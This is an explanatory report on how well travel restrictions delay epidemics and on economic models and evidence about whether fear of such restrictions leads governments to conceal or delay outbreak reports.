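Governments imposed new restrictions most often in the three days after the emergency declaration and the three days after WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, on 11 March. This held after the researchers accounted for new cases, media coverage and other major events. Japan, Jamaica and the United States were among the governments that cited one of WHO's announcements as a reason for their restrictions.

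WHO declares emergencies when the danger is growing, so timing alone cannot prove that the declarations caused the restrictions. The Ebola evidence is stronger because the epidemic had been serious for months before the declaration, yet almost no country had imposed restrictions. According to the same study, countries with MERS, which WHO had not declared an emergency, faced no comparable barriers. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak must therefore consider that its report may lead to a declaration, which may bring the heaviest restrictions.

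In early February 2020, WHO said that two-thirds of the countries departing from its advice had not officially notified it of their measures, although Article 43 requires them to.

### Why cutting travel buys little time

A travel restriction keeps a disease out only if no infected traveller gets through before the outbreak abroad ends. Otherwise it can at most delay its arrival, as with Omicron.

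Suppose ten infected travellers would arrive in a country on Monday, and the number doubles every three days. If the government stops half of them, five arrive on Monday and ten on Thursday, so the restriction delays the arrival of ten by three days. If it stops three-quarters, arrivals reach ten on Sunday, a delay of six days. In general, if cases double every *T* days and a restriction stops a share *p* of infected travellers, the delay is *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

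| Share of infected travellers stopped | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 3 weeks |
| 75% | 6 days | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 20 days | 20 weeks |

A government that stops 90% of infected travellers must stop 99% to double the delay. That will be hard if its own citizens can return freely or travellers can come through a third country.

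Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) found similar delays in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, which simulated the influenza pandemic in detail using population, commuting and airline data for 220 countries. Air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40% after the alert, partly because people chose not to fly, and this delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, and by less than 20 days even if the cut had come six weeks before the alert.

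Near-total closures sometimes delay spread much longer than the formula predicts. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a review of the influenza research, cites a simulation in which an 80% cut in travel delayed the export of cases by 5 days, a 90% cut by 12 days and a 99% cut by 132 days. The formula assumes that cases keep doubling, but if almost nobody travels, the epidemic abroad may peak and decline before many infected people leave. Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) likewise concluded in *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* that air travel restrictions would do little to delay most epidemics unless nearly all travel stopped very early.

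Nearly all of these figures come from models. The influenza review also cites one exception, an American study of a season when international flights fell by 27%. Influenza deaths peaked two weeks later than usual that season, whereas the formula would predict a delay of about two days. However, one season is weak evidence because the timing of influenza varies from year to year.

A delay helps only if a government uses it, for example to vaccinate people or prepare hospitals. A delay rarely makes the eventual epidemic much smaller. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 23 studies and found that travel restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3%. Delay can do harm if it pushes an influenza epidemic from summer into winter, when the virus spreads more easily. *Controlling Pandemic Flu* (Epstein and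 colleagues, 2007) argued that air travel restrictions would sometimes help against pandemic influenza and sometimes make matters worse.

### Did the Ebola restrictions of 2014 work?

The same cut in travel delays a slow-spreading disease for longer. Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo took about three weeks to double in the summer of 2026, so stopping three-quarters of infected travellers could have delayed a given number of infected arrivals by about six weeks. But a country that can find and isolate the occasional patient gains little from the delay, because a single imported case is unlikely to start an epidemic there.

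Otsuki and Nishiura (2016), in *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, estimated how much the 2014 travel restrictions reduced a country's risk of importing a case. They assumed the risk was higher for countries with closer airline connections to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. They fitted their model to the six countries that received their first patient between 15 July and 15 September, and assumed that from 8 August restrictions had removed 75% of flights on affected routes.

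In their simplest model, the restrictions reduced a typical country's risk of importing a case from about 3% to about 2.4%. That is a relative reduction of about 20%, but an absolute reduction of only 0.6 percentage points, or roughly one country spared an imported case out of more than 220. When the researchers also accounted for trade and migration, the relative reduction was about 18% and the absolute reduction was close to zero.

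These estimates are uncertain. They are based on only six countries, four of which had brought in patients for treatment. The model also leaves out travel by land and sea, and it counts flight routes instead of passengers. Leaving out the medical evacuations or assuming a different cut in flights did not change the overall conclusion.

African countries gained the most from the restrictions. Otsuki and Nishiura cite another simulation in which the restrictions delayed Ebola outbreaks in Africa by about 30 days. A poor country close to the epidemic could have used that month to train nurses and prepare isolation wards. Canada and Australia had less to gain because few infected people were likely to reach them and their hospitals could isolate those who did.

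### What COVID-19 showed

The COVID-19 pandemic produced far more research, but much of it is weak. *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns et al., 2021) reviewed 62 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. All 31 studies of travel restrictions relied on models. Most found some benefit, but estimates of how long restrictions delayed outbreaks ranged from less than a day to 85 days. The reviewers had very little confidence in the results.

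The evidence for quarantining travellers was more consistent, though still uncertain. Quarantine had some benefit in all 12 models, and in observational studies, quarantine combined with testing detected between 68% and 92% of infected travellers. Checking travellers only for symptoms or known exposure usually missed about half or more of those infected.

*Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) brings together five systematic reviews covering 135 studies. It concludes that quarantine was the most effective single border measure if it lasted long enough and people complied. With repeated testing, seven or eight days of quarantine detected roughly as many infections as 14 days.

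Some of the clearest benefits came from restrictions that China imposed on its own residents. On 23 January 2020 it stopped people from leaving Wuhan. The studies estimate that this prevented 70–80% of exported cases in the following weeks. In one model, other countries' restrictions on travellers from China prevented only a few hundred more cases by the end of February. All of these measures lost much of their effect within weeks, as infected travellers began to arrive from other places.

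Genetic studies of the virus, which show how often it entered a country, found similar results. Research cited by Grépin and colleagues found that Switzerland's strictest border controls reduced introductions from abroad by 86–98%. If cases were doubling every three days, the country would reach a given number of introductions 9 to 17 days later than without the controls. In Britain, most of the Delta lineages that later dominated had arrived before the government introduced hotel quarantine. Britain's Omicron restrictions did not cover the United States, which soon became an important source of that variant.

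### Places that kept the virus out

Singapore and New Zealand avoided widespread infection into 2021, and Hong Kong and mainland China did so into 2022. Systematic reviews mostly left out their overall border regimes because these combined too many measures for researchers to isolate their individual effects. Grépin and colleagues conclude that border controls played an important part, but only together with strong measures at home.

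Travel controls are more useful in a place with no local infections. Suppose two countries each admit ten infected travellers a day. In the first, 5,000 residents a day also catch the virus from one another, so stopping every traveller would reduce new infections by only 0.2%. In the second, no resident has the virus, so only the travellers could start an epidemic.

Being an island makes arrivals easier to control, but it is not enough to keep infections out. Hong Kong first restricted travellers from mainland China and eventually quarantined everyone who arrived, with tests before travel, on arrival and afterwards. It also searched for infections that got past the border. Restrictions in Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong had to cover returning residents and every country from which infected people might come. Even then, quarantine sometimes failed, and health officials had to trace and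 stop the resulting outbreaks.

Such controls lose value as a population gains immunity through vaccination or infection. They are also among the most expensive measures a government can take, and they separate families for long periods. Their success is a reason to impose comprehensive controls early and for a limited time, but not to single out the country that reported the disease first.

### When is a restriction only a penalty?

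Quarantine or medical follow-up for everyone who has been in an affected area is the easiest restriction to defend, because it covers citizens as well as foreigners. Temporary limits on departures from the affected area can also be justified, especially if the reporting country imposes them itself and other countries help pay for them.

An entry ban can be reasonable on health grounds when a new disease is spreading fast, the ban stops most infected travellers, and the government uses the time it gains. It can also be reasonable for a poor country near an outbreak if it cannot follow up arrivals or isolate patients safely. If the disease later turns out to be milder than feared, that does not mean the ban was unreasonable when it was imposed.

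Barring foreigners because of Ebola reduces an already small risk by very little, so a rich country has a weak case for doing it unless it can show that it has too few staff to follow up arrivals.

Some restrictions have no convincing health purpose. The pork bans of 2009 did not protect anyone from influenza, and excluding people by nationality makes no medical sense if they have not been near the outbreak. Such measures still harm the reporting country's people and businesses, so they amount to a penalty even if the government imposing them only wants to reassure its voters.

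A restriction that starts as protection can also become a penalty, as the US ban on travellers from southern Africa did once Omicron was common among Americans.

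## When does it pay a government to conceal an outbreak?

A government benefits from concealing an outbreak if the restrictions it can expect to avoid outweigh the early help it gives up and the risk of being caught. Economists have modelled this choice and found, surprisingly, that restrictions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage reporting, and that better tests for a disease can discourage it.

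### The basic calculation

Let *S* be a country's loss from other countries' restrictions, and *B* the disease damage it avoids by getting help early. Let *p* be the chance that others discover a concealed outbreak, and *F* the country's additional loss if they do, for example because other governments stop trusting its health reports.

A government that reports loses *S* and gains *B*. A government that conceals loses nothing if the secret holds. If others discover the outbreak, it suffers the restrictions anyway, pays *F* as well, and gets help too late to matter. Concealment therefore pays when

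(1 − *p*)*S* > *B* + *pF*

The left side is the loss from restrictions that the government can expect to avoid by concealing the outbreak, and the right side is the loss it can expect to suffer as a result. The table uses invented numbers, with *S* = 100, *B* = 30 and *F* = 20 except where the first column gives a different value.

| Situation | Expected escape, (1 − *p*)*S* | Expected price, *B* + *pF* | Better choice | Concealment pays if *p* is below |
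|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Conceal | 0.58 |
| *p* = 0.7 | 30 | 44 | Report | 0.58 |
| *p* = 0.5, restrictions halved | 25 | 40 | Report | 0.29 |
| *p* = 0.5, countries that report receive 15 | 50 | 55 | Report | 0.46 |
| *p* = 0.5, early help worth nothing | 50 | 10 | Conceal | 0.83 |

At *p* = 0.5, the government would report if other countries eased their restrictions enough to cut its loss from 100 to just under 80, so they would not have to halve them. If they eased restrictions only for countries that report, and kept the full 100 for those caught hiding an outbreak, a cut to just under 90 would be enough. A general cut is less effective because it also reduces the loss from being caught.

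Governments control only part of *S*. Lighter official restrictions would not bring back tourists and shoppers who stay away out of fear. States also conceal outbreaks because they fear damage to their reputation and public distrust of their farm products, according to *Poor transparency and corruption in disease reporting could precipitate the next pandemic* (2025), a blog post from the anti-corruption research centre U4.

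In Peru's cholera epidemic of 1991, *S* was large and *B* comparatively small. In the draft paper *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2006) judged that Peru lost far more in food sales and tourism than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. If so, even help that prevented the whole epidemic would have been worth less than the lost business. But the epidemic was too big to hide, so *p* was close to 1 and Peru had little to gain from silence.

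The same reasoning applies to South Africa, which could have hidden Omicron for a few days at most. Under the rule, a self-interested government would have reported promptly, as South Africa did, although its scientists gave a more generous reason for sharing the news.

*F* is probably small in most cases. Malani points out that WHO can be sure a country hid an outbreak only after the outbreak has grown into an epidemic. By then other countries have usually restricted trade, and few governments want to punish a suffering population. If *F* were zero in the example, the government would gain from concealment for any *p* up to 0.7.

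The rule assumes that a government decides only once whether to conceal an outbreak, but a government can also wait and see. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the outbreak will die out within two weeks without anyone noticing. If it persists, the government reports late, when help is worth only 15. Reporting at once costs 70, while waiting costs an average of 51, so a government has reason to wait even if it intends to report an outbreak that persists.

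### What trading partners infer from silence

So far *S* has been a fixed number, but other governments choose their restrictions according to what they believe. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) therefore treats the decision as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others try to infer it from what that player does.

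*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan 2007), a revised draft of the earlier paper, sets out in detail the moves in a game among a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners and WHO.

1. WHO offers to subsidise disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to spend on it.
2. An outbreak may occur. If it does, the country detects it with a probability that rises with spending on surveillance.
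3. If the country has a positive test result, it decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, WHO chooses how much medical help to send while trading partners choose how severe their restrictions will be.
5. The outbreak may grow into an epidemic and spread abroad. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely, and restrictions reduce the deaths it causes in other countries.

Only the country knows its own risk of an outbreak and its test results. WHO and the country's trading partners know how risk varies across countries and see whether this country reports. The country can prove a positive result but not a negative one, because officials could fake a negative result by testing only healthy people.

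In the simplest version, nobody can discover a concealed outbreak, so the country reports only if *S* is no greater than *B*. Malani and Laxminarayan calculate *B* by multiplying the reduction in the probability of an epidemic by the harm an epidemic would do at home. If help cuts the probability from 40% to 10% and an epidemic would do 100 units of harm, *B* is 30.

WHO controls the help, but trading partners decide on the restrictions. They decide after the report, weighing the danger to their own people against their own lost trade and ignoring what the reporting country loses. Worsnop described this commitment problem. WHO has a similar one, because it cannot credibly threaten to withhold help from a country that needs it.

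### Restrictions on silent countries

Trading partners know that a country that reports no outbreak may have missed one or hidden it, so they may restrict trade with it as a precaution. Malani and Laxminarayan call such measures "preemptive sanctions". These sanctions encourage reporting because a country that already faces some restrictions has less to lose by reporting an outbreak.

If *R* is the loss a country suffers from suspicion alone when it stays silent, a government gains by concealing an outbreak only when (1 − *p*)(*S* − *R*) exceeds *B* + *pF*. In the original example with *p* = 0.5, setting *R* at 30 reduces the left side from 50 to 35. The right side is still 40, so the government reports the outbreak.

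The 2007 draft lists real cases of preemptive restrictions, but not all of them are convincing. Malani and Laxminarayan are mainly interested in human outbreaks, so they count a restriction as preemptive if it comes before any person has caught the disease from an animal. This includes a 2005 US ban on poultry from countries that had reported bird flu in animals. For an agriculture minister deciding whether to report sick chickens, that ban was an ordinary penalty for reporting. Vietnam's ban the same year on poultry from 16 countries is a better example, because Malani and Laxminarayan classify it as coming before any outbreak in animals.

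The 2026 US ban on South Sudan, which had reported no Ebola, is a clearer case, as are the 2021 bans on some of South Africa's neighbours.

A serious drawback of these restrictions is that most silent countries have no outbreak to report, and would lose trade and visitors so that a few others had less reason to conceal one. Article 43 also requires a specific health risk or a declared emergency, so a general suspicion of concealment would be a poor legal basis for a ban.

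Malani's 2006 draft proposes letting WHO audit a country's surveillance and vouch for its negative results. Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Trading partners cannot tell them apart, so they assume each has the average risk of 5%. The two safest countries gain by accepting an audit. The other two then average 7%, so the country with a 6% risk also gains by accepting. Only the riskiest country still refuses, and its refusal reveals its risk. If audits sometimes missed outbreaks, trading partners would remain somewhat suspicious of audited countries, so fewer countries would volunteer. WHO would also need far more staff and money than it has.

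### Why better tests may not bring more reports

When a test is more accurate, a positive report alarms trading partners more and silence reassures them more, so they impose harsher restrictions on countries that report and lighter ones on those that do not. Both changes weaken a government's incentive to report.

For example, suppose early help is worth 90 if an outbreak is real and nothing if the test is wrong. With a poor test, only 60% of positive results are correct, so help is worth 54 on average. Trading partners impose restrictions costing 60 on a country that reports. Because the test also misses outbreaks, they impose restrictions costing 10 on a country that reports nothing. Reporting adds 50 to the country's losses and brings help worth 54, so the government reports.

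With a better test, 95% of positive results are correct, and help is worth 85.5 on average. But restrictions now cause a loss of 95 for a country that reports and only 2 for one that stays silent. Reporting therefore adds 93 to the country's losses, more than the help is worth, so in this example the better test leads the government to conceal a result it would otherwise have reported.

Better tests can also make a government more willing to disclose an outbreak. They show WHO where its help will do most good, so it may send more, and the extra help can outweigh the harsher restrictions. Malani and Laxminarayan claim only that improved technology need not increase disclosure.

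They also think health agencies focused too much on tests that miss few infections and too little on tests that raise few false alarms. A country that reports a false alarm suffers restrictions but gains nothing from foreign doctors, because it has no outbreak for them to help contain. India's plague scare of 1994 was close to being such a false alarm.

### Rumours and WHO's power to publish

Informal surveillance is less likely to discourage reporting. A government does not choose whether newspapers and laboratories abroad will pick up signs of an outbreak. If they do, trading partners may impose restrictions even if the government has reported nothing, which reduces the advantage of silence. In the rule, more informal surveillance raises both *p* and *R*.

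Rumours are often wrong. Malani cites a finding by WHO's Western Pacific office that 31 of the 40 rumours it picked up over five weeks in early 2004 were false. The 2006 draft calls such errors a possible "blessing in disguise", because they give countries a reason to invite WHO in to clear their names. But this does little to help a country that loses exports over a rumour before WHO's inspectors arrive.

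Other governments impose restrictions over a concealed outbreak only if they learn of it. Before the Regulations were revised in 2005, WHO could not alert its members to an outbreak it knew about without the affected country's consent. The working paper *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) models how WHO's power to publish without consent changed governments' decisions to report.

In Ge's model, countries with close ties to the major Western powers report outbreaks whether or not they think WHO would publish the news anyway. Those powers send them more help and restrict them less, partly because cutting off a close partner would hurt the powers' own economies. Isolated countries expect little help and heavy restrictions, so they report only if they think WHO will publish the news anyway. Ge finds some support for this in WHO's published outbreak reports.

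The model also predicts that WHO will use its power unevenly. Overriding a government damages WHO's relations with it, so WHO will do it only if other countries' response will help enough to justify the damage. WHO is most likely to override the most isolated countries, which face the strongest restrictions. The world learns of more outbreaks as a result, but isolated countries suffer restrictions they could previously have avoided.

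### The incentive not to look

A government that expects to lose by reporting can also spend less on finding outbreaks. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of an outbreak each year, early help is worth 30, and a new laboratory network would raise the chance of detecting an outbreak in time from 50% to 80%. The network would be worth 0.9 a year to the country if reports brought no restrictions, but only 0.3 if each report brought restrictions costing 20. With those restrictions, even a government that reported every outbreak it found would turn down a network costing 0.5 a year.

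A government that never tests for an outbreak also has an advantage over one that conceals it, because it has no results to be caught hiding. In the original example with *p* = 0.65, an outbreak costs the government an average of 70 if it reports, 78 if it conceals and 65 if it never tested. Raising *F* would make concealment less attractive but would not affect a government that chose not to test, so some governments that would otherwise have tested and concealed might stop testing.

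This leaves out the domestic value of knowing about an outbreak, since a government that tells nobody abroad can still isolate patients and trace their contacts. In the 2007 version of the model, countries have no medical resources, so those that do not intend to report spend nothing on surveillance. In Malani's earlier version, countries have some medical resources, so even those that do not intend to report keep looking for outbreaks for their own benefit. Real governments are closer to the earlier version, and the incentive not to look should be strongest where hospitals could do little with the information.

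Outside money may not remove this incentive. In the 2006 draft, a surveillance grant smaller than what the country already spends replaces the country's own spending. If WHO demands the test results in return, a government that would rather conceal outbreaks may cut its own spending further, leaving less for WHO to find. The grant increases total surveillance only if it exceeds what the country would have spent by itself.

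Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, report that countries have least reason to look for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because early detection brings less benefit in either case. When countries can control outbreaks better, more diseases are worth looking for, but governments may also take less care to prevent outbreaks.

### Who decides, and when the losses come

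The rule treats a government as a single decision-maker, but news of an outbreak has to pass through clinics, districts and ministries. For a district official, *S* might be a closed market or a lost job, and compensation paid to the national treasury might never reach the district. If there are three levels and officials at each one pass on 80% of the cases they hear about, only about half reach the top. The national government could report everything it knew and still miss many outbreaks.

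*A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* (Saak and Hennessy, 2016) shows that local officials can also report too much. In the model, local agencies that suspect an outbreak ask a higher authority to investigate, but the authority cannot test everywhere. Agencies over-report symptoms when controlling the disease is cheap and under-report them when it is expensive. Foreign restrictions play no part in this, so lifting them would not by itself make local reports accurate. The model also predicts that agencies report symptoms less often when a disease is more infectious, although other countries most need to hear about those outbreaks.

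China's national government also contributed to the delay in reporting SARS. According to Malani and Laxminarayan, health authorities in Guangdong told the national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. WHO had received an alert from its media-monitoring system on 27 November 2002, and Ge writes that the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for more information.

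Leaders may also care less about later losses. Restrictions usually follow soon after a report, while the damage from an epidemic and the cost of being caught may be months away. Suppose a leader gives later losses half the weight of immediate ones. With the original numbers, reporting then costs 85 (100 in restrictions minus 15 for the discounted value of help), while concealment costs only 60 even if discovery is certain. Such a leader would hide the outbreak even knowing it would be discovered, perhaps to get through an election or a tourist season first.

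Malani's 2006 draft allows for this kind of discounting, and also for a government that cares little about deaths among its own people. Either makes early help less valuable to the person deciding, even if it is just as valuable to the country.

The models cover a single outbreak, and Malani and Laxminarayan acknowledge that repeated dealings could change the results. A country that expects more outbreaks may want to protect a reputation for honesty, as WHO's cholera specialists argued in 1970 when they praised India's regular reports. That would make *F* larger for the country, but by less for a leader who expects to leave office before the next outbreak.

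## Does fear of restrictions delay reporting in practice?

Fear of restrictions probably delays some outbreak reports, but nobody has reliably measured how many or by how long. Weak surveillance is a better documented cause of delay. The two are hard to tell apart because the records show only a late report, or none, whether officials failed to notice an outbreak or kept it quiet.

### What reporting officials say

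The most direct evidence of motive comes from people whose job is to report outbreaks. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024) summarises answers from two studies in which researchers surveyed and interviewed officials connected with National IHR Focal Points, the offices that notify WHO. The officials agreed that poor surveillance and reporting systems were a major barrier at every level. At the national level, they also named fear of damage to tourism and trade, along with "political challenges".

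These officials know the reporting process firsthand, but their general opinions about what delays reports don't show that a ministry held back any particular one, or how much each barrier matters.

Further down the reporting chain, practical problems are the main cause of delay. A nurse who cannot get a blood sample to a laboratory will report late whether or not the government fears losing tourism. Officials from Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda listed laboratories, transport, communications, trained staff and cooperation between agencies among the factors that speed up or delay reports. Field epidemiologists gave similar answers in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, though they also described political, socioeconomic and bureaucratic barriers.

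The widest survey of this research is a 2025 scoping review, which maps what researchers have and have not studied. Talwar, Sayeed and colleagues searched 5,177 records on human, animal and environmental health and selected 151. They found substantial evidence of technical barriers in every region and sector, and substantial evidence that farmers resist reporting disease. They found less evidence for other barriers.

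The farmers are a useful comparison because they face a similar penalty on a smaller scale. A farmer who reports sick animals may lose the herd or the right to sell it, and this seems to discourage reports. There is less evidence about governments, which may partly be because they are hard to study. Researchers can count laboratories, but officials who concealed an outbreak have little reason to agree to an interview.

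### Unwilling or unable?

Worsnop compared the two explanations statistically in *Concealing Disease*, a 2019 study of how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Countries especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers reported later, even after the analysis accounted for their capacity to detect an outbreak, which suggests that weak surveillance was not the only cause of delay. Countries whose governments faced stronger political opposition at home also reported later.

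The first result is consistent with fear of restrictions. The second suggests that some governments delay for domestic reasons, perhaps to keep political opponents from using the outbreak against them, and fewer restrictions by other countries would not prevent those delays.

The strength of the study's support for a causal claim depends on how well it measured capacity. One of its two data sources was the outbreak record behind *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, which tracks how long outbreaks took to reach stages such as discovery, laboratory confirmation and verification by WHO. Verification generally requires both a laboratory result and the consent of the national authorities, so a late verification date can be due to a slow laboratory or to national authorities that were unwilling to consent.

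A national measure of capacity can't fully separate lack of capacity from unwillingness to report. A country may have an excellent laboratory in its capital and none within a day's drive of the village where an outbreak begins. If countries that depend on tourism or farm exports tend to have such gaps, some of their lack of capacity would look like unwillingness in the analysis.

*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* has the same problem. It compared the dates of WHO's reports with those on ProMED-mail, a service through which health specialists share outbreak news. The gap was associated with both civil liberties and human development. Civil liberties may affect how open a government is, but richer and freer countries also often have better communications, which the study could not account for. It also did not measure what governments stood to lose from restrictions.

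### Meningitis and the pilgrimage to Mecca

A change in policy offers a better test, because researchers can compare the same countries before and after it. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) identifies two such changes in the history of meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection that causes regular epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa.

The first change followed an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988 Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine then cost $55, more than many African travellers could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on pilgrims from countries where the disease was common, so a government might have kept quiet about cases to spare its citizens the extra attention. The second change followed a large African epidemic in 1996. WHO set up a group to supply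 subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that cases had passed an epidemic threshold, so a country now had to report its cases to get this help.

The researchers collected meningitis reports from 54 African countries for 1966 to 2002. For their main analysis, which begins in 1980, they recorded whether each country reported any cases in a given year and whether that had changed from the year before. They used reports of measles, which neither policy covered, to check for general changes in reporting. They left out 1988 and 1996 because the policies started partway through those years.

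The table gives their estimates of how much the trend in the share of countries reporting differed from the trend before 1988, in percentage points a year.

| Reports analysed | Hajj rules, 1989–1995 | Vaccine supply, 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, all countries | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles, all countries | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |
| Meningitis, countries more than 1% Muslim | −5.4 | +5.3 |
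| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 | +13.5 |

A drop of five percentage points among 54 countries means nearly three fewer countries reporting each year. But in the comparison with measles, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 0.7, so chance could explain the decline. The rise after 1996 is much less likely to be due to chance, with a range of roughly 2.7 to 10.5 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that help encourages reports than that fear suppresses them.

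The comparison between Muslim and other countries adds little evidence. Laxminarayan and his co-authors expected the Hajj rules to have a larger effect in Muslim countries, and the estimates fit that expectation. But the number of observations implies that the other group contained only six countries, and the estimate for that group is far too imprecise to show a difference.

The number of countries reporting meningitis fell, but the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Most of the countries that stopped reporting were outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Between 1966 and 1979, countries in the belt had reported more than four times as many cases on average as the others. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with only a few cases could credibly claim to have none, but a country with regular epidemics could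 not. After 1996, reporting rose most sharply outside the belt.

Vaccination might instead have prevented some outbreaks. The researchers reply that countries with the most meningitis should then have stopped reporting cases too. That reply is not quite enough, because their measure records only whether a country reported any cases at all. A country with thousands of domestic infections would still report some if its pilgrims came back healthy, but a country whose few cases had arrived with pilgrims in 1987 might truly have had none a few years later.

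Other facts favour the researchers' reading. Many pilgrims entered Saudi Arabia unvaccinated, the disease broke out again in Mecca and Jeddah in 1988 and 1992, and the number of countries reporting kept falling until 1995, eight years after the 1987 outbreak.

The rise after 1996 could also be explained by a standard method for reporting meningitis, which WHO introduced along with the vaccine supply. The researchers expected better procedures to help most inside the belt and to raise the number of cases reported, but the larger change was in whether countries outside the belt reported at all. They still caution that their observational study cannot prove cause and effect.

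Even a perfect version of this study would show only a little about border closures, because the Saudi rule was mild, it applied to all pilgrims whether or not their country had reported, and officials did not enforce it strictly. If so weak a threat did reduce reporting, a flight ban might reduce it much more. Annual data also can't show whether a country reported an outbreak within a day or after six months.

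### Reports after WHO gained the power to publish

The 2005 revision of the Regulations, which let WHO publish news of an outbreak without the government's consent, provides another before-and-after comparison. If Ge's model is right, governments on poor terms with the Western powers should have changed their behaviour most.

To test this, Ge collected 2,874 reports from Disease Outbreak News, the web page where WHO announces outbreaks, and counted them by country and year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's political distance from the United States by how differently the two voted in the United Nations General Assembly. Reporting by distant and close countries followed similar trends before 2005, but afterwards distant countries' reports increased relative to those of close ones. Ge found no such change when measuring distance from China or Russia instead.

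The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. For a country with one report a year, about the average, the simplest analysis implies roughly 0.15 extra reports a year for each point of distance from the United States. The estimate rises to nearly 0.8 when Ge allows each country its own changing trend over time.

The result held when Ge removed the reports that gave no indication of government cooperation, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to WHO publishing more without asking. It also held after Ge accounted for outbreaks recorded in a separate medical database. Distant countries' number of reports per outbreak fell, so they weren't merely sending more updates about the same outbreaks.

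If governments reported more once silence protected them less, they had probably kept some earlier outbreaks quiet deliberately. This is only indirect evidence that they did so for fear of restrictions. Ge infers that politically distant countries expected harsher restrictions, partly because travel bans during COVID-19 were stricter between politically distant countries. But a government at odds with Washington may also dislike admitting weakness to rivals, and SARS may have changed what governments considered normal. Ge tests the SARS explanation using the strength of each country's legal institutions and still finds an effect of political distance.

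### The outbreaks missing from the data

These datasets all leave out outbreaks that nobody outside the country ever discovered, which are the ones that matter most here. A secretive country can therefore appear to report promptly.

Suppose a country has ten outbreaks. It reports four after five days, admits three after 40 days because foreign journalists have found them, and hides the other three. A researcher sees seven outbreaks with an average delay of 20 days. If the journalists had found nothing, the country would have hidden six outbreaks and its measured delay would have been only five days. It would then have looked faster than an honest neighbour that reported all ten of its outbreaks after ten days.

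For this reason, data on delays will often understate the effect of fear. The data can also overstate it if weak surveillance hides outbreaks in countries that have little to lose from restrictions, because those countries' worst delays are then missing from the comparison.

The problem is plain in *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015), which compared official and informal reports of the same outbreaks. The researchers began with 170 outbreaks that official sources had announced online in the second half of 2012, and found matching reports from news sites and other informal sources for 111. They then rated each disease from 1 to 5 for its potential social, economic and political impact. If governments were delaying the most damaging news, official sources should have lagged further behind informal ones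 on the diseases with higher ratings.

The average severity was 3.58 where the official report came first and 3.68 where the informal one did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a large effect of fear. But the sample began with official announcements, so it excluded outbreaks that governments never admitted. Governments may also watch more carefully for dangerous diseases, which would offset some deliberate delay.

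There is moderately good causal evidence that incentives influence whether governments report outbreaks. The evidence that travel and trade restrictions in particular discourage reporting is weaker, and nobody has a credible estimate of how many days fear of them delays it. A convincing study would need internal records showing when officials learned of an outbreak and when they told WHO, and would have to compare countries that expected restrictions with similar countries that did not.

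### Documented delays and denials

Individual cases can provide dates that statistics lack. According to Ge, China confirmed the SARS outbreak only after WHO asked a second time, on 10 February 2003. That was 75 days after WHO's first alert. The government said the disease was under control and refused a request to investigate on site, which left WHO unsure how fast the virus was spreading. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

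China was clearly reluctant to report, but fear of foreign restrictions is only one possible reason. Local officials' fear of their superiors, or a general habit of secrecy, would have led to the same reporting dates.

Tanzania has provided two more recent cases. On 10 September 2019 WHO learned through informal channels that a patient in Dar es Salaam had died of a suspected infectious disease, and the next day it heard unofficially that a test for Ebola had been positive. On 14 September the government told WHO that there was no Ebola in the country, but it declined to have the result checked at a WHO-approved laboratory abroad. A week later WHO made an unusual public complaint that it had not received the clinical details or test results.

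Nobody outside the government can say whether the patient had Ebola, so the record shows that Tanzania refused to share information, but only possibly that it concealed an outbreak. Tourism is one of the country's main sources of foreign currency, which gave the government an obvious motive for denial. But President John Magufuli's government also stopped publishing COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020, when borders were closing to almost everyone and secrecy could do little to avoid restrictions.

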